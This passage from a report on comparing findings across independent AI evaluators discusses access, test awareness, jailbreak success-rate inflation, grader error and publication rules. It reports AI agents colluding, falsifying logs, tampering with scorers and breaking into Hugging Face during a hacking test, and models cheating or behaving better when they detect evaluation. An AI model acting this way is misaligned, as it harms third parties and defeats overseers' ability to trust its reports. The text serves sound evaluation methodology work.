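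That discovery took a couple of days and no special access, but someone had to read the transcripts closely enough to notice that the model's description did not match its code. An evaluator who relied on the graders' totals would have noticed little except that the model seemed more honest.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called highly persistent.

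OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden data without breaking into the target. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

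The agents tried to falsify their records, replace the target programs and interfere with the scoring. On July 11 some began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually took part. Some went ahead even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

A two-week review before launch could not have protected Hugging Face from the unreleased model, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case, because OpenAI released it to the general public after the test had started and two days before the attack. Several outside groups had already examined it, and METR and UK AISI had both seen it cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models in a set of UK AISI's tests had cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%.

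Outside reviewers saw warning signs in GPT-5.6 Sol, but spotting a tendency to cheat is different from predicting that hundreds of agents would organise an attack. To prevent the break-in, a reviewer would have needed to examine OpenAI's test environment and ask what agents could do if they got out. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI agents had escaped weak internal controls before independent reviewers had meaningfully scrutinised those controls.

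After the break-in, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days on site over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR described as often unreliable. They also could not query the unreleased model themselves.

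The records were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Anyone who counts problems by reading an agent's logs has to consider that the agent may have changed the logs.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording, though it stood by its conclusions.

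OpenAI said it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in, including some training for Astra, and restarted a large paused run on August 28. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported on September 1 that Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that models like Astra must pass before the company uses them internally.

That internal test comes at a more useful time than a review just before public launch, but OpenAI runs it. Outsiders could run such a test only if they had access during training, which embedded assessments are partly meant to provide. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help but would not solve the underlying problem. He said it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

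### Models that recognise a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test awareness. Their guesses about the scoring led them to behave worse. A model that recognises a test can also behave better than usual, so evaluators miss problems.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A low count of problems from those tests is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave as well with real users, although the figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested or that it changed its behaviour every time.

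peralice's tests suggest how large the effect could be. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative. The drop may also be unusually large, because peralice chose the line that had made the most difference in an earlier experiment.

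Suppose an evaluator runs such a test ten times. If the model cheats 34% of the time, the evaluator has less than a 2% chance of seeing no cheating. If it cheats only 7% of the time because it has noticed the test, that chance is about 48%. Nearly half of such evaluators would therefore report no cheating by a model that cheats about a third of the time when it sees no sign of a test.

Developers have the same problem. In Anthropic's automated audits, an AI judge concluded in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts that internal signs of test awareness were linked to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic's system card includes little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

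Anthropic's 43% cannot be compared directly with UK AISI's 96%, because UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic looked for an effect on the model's choices. The true rate may be higher than either organisation can measure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

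Test awareness does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones.

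The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than their awareness of being tested. Those that correctly guessed they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in a test, its performance did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

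This part of the study is an experiment, so it is stronger evidence than the comparison with real work, where the researchers could match cases only roughly. Its results mean that a high count of failures can also be misleading, because the evaluator may have found a dangerous model or written a confusing test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up on the July incident for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often decided for invalid reasons that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

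Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are more aware of being tested. A count of problems alone will not settle the question, since the two organisations studied the same incident in detail and still disagree.

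Test awareness also makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one, even on the same tests. OpenAI has found that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Evaluators could then find fewer problems in the newer model because it recognises more easily that it is being tested.

If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the developer and the outside evaluator will both miss the same fault. Using different tests helps only if the model fails to detect at least one of them.

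Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with this. Evaluators could then look for signs of awareness that the model does not write down, or adjust its internal state to reduce the awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Few outside evaluators have had such access before a release.

Hsu and Arnesen also had the advantage of being able to compare tests with anonymised records of how people used OpenAI's coding tool. No outside evaluator can do this for a model nobody has used yet. The developer may have records of its own staff using the model, but the best evidence of how it behaves with customers becomes available only after release.

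## Why counts from different institutions are hard to compare

In 2025 OpenAI credited UK AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports and CAISI with two new flaws. These counts are not a reliable measure of the institutes' relative skill at finding problems, because UK AISI spent months attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two products, while CAISI looked for security holes in one.

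OpenAI also counted reports for one institute and flaws for the other, and one report can describe several flaws. METR gave a rate, finding that o3 tried to cheat in about 1–2% of cases. Someone adding up findings could count that as one problem or count each attempt separately.

### Remits, checkpoints and access

Two institutions can test the same model at the same time and still produce counts that can't be compared. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, they ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the findings with OpenAI before the launch. Complementary tests sensibly cover more subjects, but if one institute had found five problems and the other two, the gap might only have meant that o1 was worse in one subject than in another.

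A count can also come from a version of the model that was never released. Apollo Research got its alarming results on Claude Opus 4 from an early checkpoint, while Anthropic got milder results from later versions. Comparing the two directly would make Apollo look better at finding problems, although much of the difference probably came from fixes Anthropic made to the later versions.

In the 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI, each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. OpenAI wrote that this made an exact comparison difficult to do fairly, and Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave up on precise comparisons for similar reasons. Leaving out tests that rely on private reasoning made the comparison fairer, but faults that show up only in that reasoning went uncounted in all six models.

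### How many times the tester tries

Researchers often report jailbreak tests as an "attack success rate", which is usually the share of forbidden requests for which the tester got at least one harmful answer, not the share of attempts that worked. Extra attempts can therefore raise the rate but never lower it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

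In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the second had one. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

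The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models. On one model, one attack beat another by 32 percentage points under the original settings. When both were limited to five answers per request, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how that attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. Two of the three models date from 2023, so swings this large may not occur with the leading models of 2026, but extra attempts can still raise an attack's success rate on any model whose answers vary.

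### Deciding what counts as harmful

Testing produces far more answers than people can read, so another AI model often grades them. In OpenAI's half of the 2025 exercise, the Claude models matched o3 on one jailbreak test only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

The grader tended to wrongly fail answers that redirected a request instead of refusing it. In one case, a simulated landlord wanted to keep out families and disabled people without sounding prejudiced. Claude Sonnet 4 flatly refused to help, and the grader gave it credit. Claude Opus 4 steered the landlord towards lawful criteria, such as credit scores and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI found such errors for every model but more often for Claude, perhaps because Claude was more likely to redirect a request than to refuse it.

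OpenAI's scoring method probably magnified the errors. Its main score covered only the 10% of results graded most harmful, where false alarms are concentrated. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly marks 5% of its answers as harmful. Half of the answers counted in the model's score would then be false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a grader's mistakes when the tester makes one attempt per request:

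reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models each give a harmful answer half the time. With the first, the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, so it reports a rate of 60%. With the second, the grader catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, so it reports 40%. The grader is right 80% of the time with both models, yet the first appears much more dangerous. A study that reports only the grader's overall accuracy does not rule out this kind of error.

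Different graders can produce very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that looked only for typical refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to an AI grader that also judged how specific and convincing each answer was. The attack ranked first of eight with the first grader and last with the second. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request. The lower figure is clearly closer to the truth in this case, but as they point out, a disagreement between graders does not by itself show which one is wrong.

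Sometimes results are hard to compare because the test requests don't accurately measure what they are meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's ban on political uses, a category in which it reported a success rate of over 80%. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. They conclude that two success rates can be compared only if both studies set out to measure the same thing and measured it accurately.

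Anthropic's scores in the 2025 exercise depended heavily on the 250 prompts its automated tester started from. Bowman and colleagues called this set "fairly arbitrary" and the absolute scores "not meaningful". More prompts about weapons, for example, would probably have raised every model's misuse score. They still put some trust in clear differences between models, since all the models had faced the same set. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than o3, but it cannot show how many faults either model had.

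A shared set of prompts can still favour one developer's models. In a test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that human testers had developed against particular models and replayed them word for word to others. Claude did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks targeted its own models. Attacks developed against Claude might well have reversed the result.

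### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have measured some of these effects with shared tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Singapore and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had run three joint exercises by 2026.

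The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise. Three institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension.

| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
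| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, the institutes' software extracted the model's answers in different ways and cut off its written working at different lengths. Staff discovered this only after sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. In reading, nobody had made a mistake, but the American institute had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

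These differences arose among teams that met every week and used questions with known answers. Judging whether a model has been jailbroken or has lied is harder, and evaluators usually do it without seeing each other's code. The institutes suggested that teams agree on their methods before testing, including how to report negative results.

The second exercise tested safety in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, compared an AI grader with human reviewers who knew each language. The grader and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

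Local law also affected what counted as a failure, so the same answer could be a finding in one country and acceptable in another. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping would not have been illegal there.

Human judgment was still somewhat reliable. When a model's English answer and its answer in another language got different verdicts, Vij and colleagues traced over 80% of the cases to real differences between the answers. But they warned that they had few reviewers, who occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

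In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23–41%. People sometimes disagreed with each other too, with one seeing harm in a sequence of actions where another saw none. The institutes gave each model only 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points was about three tasks.

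The definition of failure was broad. If a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, an agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or if it refused the task. On some tasks, it could also fail because it was unable to use its tools. An incompetent agent and a dangerous one could therefore get the same score, so the pass rate is a poor substitute for a count of safety problems.

British, European and Australian teams ran the hacking part of the exercise from a common starting set-up, which seems to have helped. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools did not significantly change the success rate, and doubling the amount of text the agent could process helped it solve almost no extra tasks.

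Luck still affected the results. On one set of 79 tasks, one of the two models had mixed results on 45, solving each in some of its ten attempts but not in others. Two equally good reviewers who had each made a single attempt would have reported different lists.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been the testers' fault. The summary and the full report also differ on which of the two models did worse when the testers made its output more random.

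The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance explains how to keep model settings and scoring comparable. This should prevent a repeat of the mathematics problem. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance covers automated tests, which use repeatable methods and need no direct human judgment. Experts who spend a week looking for a new jailbreak work very differently. UK AISI also wrote that participants at a meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a standard reporting template should be.

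### What evaluators may publish

Suppose two evaluators each find 20 problems. One is free to publish them all and does, while the other needs the developer's approval and gets it only for the 12 problems that the developer has already fixed. The public sees counts of 20 and 12 and may wrongly conclude that the second evaluator was less thorough or that the model it tested was safer.

The rules for what outside evaluators could publish were still in dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October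 8, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Both companies said they needed to protect confidential information, a reasonable concern when outsiders work in their offices. But another person told Reuters that information a lab regards as a trade secret may also be needed to judge how dangerous its model is.

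On October 15, Anthropic described three levels of access with different publication rights, CNA reported. Evaluators at the first level need approval to publish. Evaluators at the second and third levels do not, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. SecureBio is at the first level and METR is at the third. If METR publishes ten problems and SecureBio publishes two, outsiders will not know how much of the difference comes from Anthropic's publication rules.

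Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has different publication rules. According to terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

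That right to disclose a refusal is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing. An evaluator could also publish how many findings were withheld and how severe they were. Severity matters because the worst findings could be the most likely to be withheld. A serious weakness in a safeguard may be impossible to describe without revealing how the safeguard works.

Developers can also limit a count before the report is written, by giving investigators incomplete data. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. The two groups later changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

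Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This might reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also rule out some of the counts that are easiest to compare, because an evaluator working at both Anthropic and OpenAI can use the same methods and the same definition of a problem at each.

Some variation in the rules is probably unavoidable. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that governments, companies and independent researchers disclose different things because their interests differ. It favours openness, except about details that could help an attacker. Even with that exception, evaluators should be able to publish the number of findings they withhold.

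### Designs that would allow a comparison

In a blind double review, two institutions would receive the same checkpoint, the same access and the same number of hours, and neither would see the other's results. Before they began, the developer would give a neutral body a sealed, dated list of the problems it already knew about. After both reviews, the neutral body would merge duplicates under a single rule. It could then report how many problems each institution had found and how many were missing from the developer's list. It could also use the overlap between the two institutions' findings to roughly estimate how many problems remained unfound.

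This design pays two teams to do much of the same work when qualified evaluators are scarce. Its weakness is that the teams must keep their findings secret from each other, but if a reviewer finds a universal jailbreak on the second day, the developer should be told immediately. The developer could repair a separate copy of the model while both reviews continued on the original, but its staff would then know where to look, and their later discoveries would no longer show what they would have found alone.

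Planted flaws would show how much each reviewer misses. A developer or neutral body would train known flaws into a copy of the model, as researchers did in the experiment with a hidden objective. Suppose each of two models contains 20 planted flaws. One reviewer finds 12 of them in the first model, along with 30 natural flaws. Another finds six in the second model, along with 20 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the first reviewer caught 60% of them and the second 30%. The first model then had about 50 natural flaws and the second about 67, so the second model had more natural flaws even though its reviewer found fewer.

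This calculation assumes that reviewers find planted flaws at the same rate as real ones. But people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and reviewers may search harder when they know there is something to find. Someone also has to pay for the extra training and make sure the copy with planted flaws never reaches customers, and reviewers will spend time on flaws that the real product doesn't have.

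Developers choose their reviewers and may send the most worrying models to the most experienced ones. A lottery could prevent this by randomly assigning each model to an institution, much as plants were randomly assigned to the new audit rules in the Gujarat trial. Every possible reviewer would need a contract, security clearance and working tools before the draw, which would be expensive for those not chosen.

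A lottery could also determine which models get any outside review before release, but it would be hard to defend leaving out a model with critical hacking abilities. It would be more acceptable to give every model a basic early review and use the lottery to assign additional reviewers. This would measure the value of an additional reviewer, but not of the basic review. Developers might also drop out after a lottery result they disliked, and those that stayed might be the ones with the least to hide.

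Staggering access is the best way to test whether its timing matters. Three similar teams might each spend 50 hours on the same checkpoint, with one team randomly assigned to start four weeks before release, one two weeks before and one on release day. If the last team found as many problems as the first, early access would have led to earlier repairs but not to more discoveries.

The developer would have to keep the old checkpoint running after moving to a newer one, and the last team to get access might spend its time on faults that customers will never encounter. That team could also read about other people's jailbreaks online, which would spoil the comparison between equal searches. The White House's request that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does may have created a crude version of staggered access, but the order was not set by lottery and different institutes did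 the testing at each stage.

### A common set of tests

Using a common set of tests is cheaper than any of these designs and removes many differences in settings, units and grading. The three institutes in the first joint exercise got mathematics scores within two percentage points of each other once they had resolved their software issues.

Reviewers who run only common tests can find only the problems that the test designers anticipated. A standard test would be unlikely to have uncovered the obscure fault that METR's researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring system. If the common tests miss a problem, every institution that relies on them will miss it too, and their agreement will look like evidence that the model is safe.

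One compromise is for reviewers to run both common tests and tests of their own, and report the results separately. A reviewer with ten working days could spend two on the common tests and eight on its own. The common tests would be suitable for comparing models, while the reviewer's own tests would be more likely to find unexpected problems. A reviewer with only four days would give up a quarter of its time by spending even one day on common tests.

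### How many releases a study would need

A well-designed study can still be inconclusive if it covers too few models. In an invented example, reviewers find an average of 10 problems per release without early access and 12 with it. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent random events, their variance equals their average. Counts that average 10 then typically vary by √10, or about 3, so a single release with 12 findings doesn't show that early access helped.

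Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Those two choices produce the multiplier (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The number of releases needed in each group is then:

7.85 × (10 + 12) / (12 − 10)² ≈ 43

With two groups, the study would need about 86 releases in total. Real counts would probably vary more than this estimate assumes, because some models have many more flaws than others and some reviewers split one weakness into several findings. If the variance were three times as large, each group would need about 130 releases.

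| Average findings per release | Releases per group | Releases per group with triple the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10 to 12 | 43 | 130 |
| Rises from 10 to 15 | 8 | 24 |
| Rises from 1 to 1.2 | 430 | 1,300 |

The last row could represent severe findings, which are rarer and matter most. A 20% rise in severe findings would be practically impossible to detect this way.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between April and November 2026. If five large American labs each released four major models a year, there would be 20 releases a year. A study of 86 releases would take more than four years, and one of 260 would take 13. Models, reviewers and testing tools would change greatly in that time, so later results might not be comparable with earlier ones.

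A rise from 10 to 15 would take less than a year to detect, or about two and a half years if the variance were three times as large.

Researchers could also save time by having two teams review every release, one with early access and one without. An unusually flawed model would raise both teams' counts, so comparing the two counts would remove much of the variation between models. Even with triple the variance, about 45 releases would be enough to detect the rise from 10 to 12 if differences between models caused all the extra variance. At 20 releases a year, that would take a little over two years if all five labs took part and there were enough evaluators to review every model twice.
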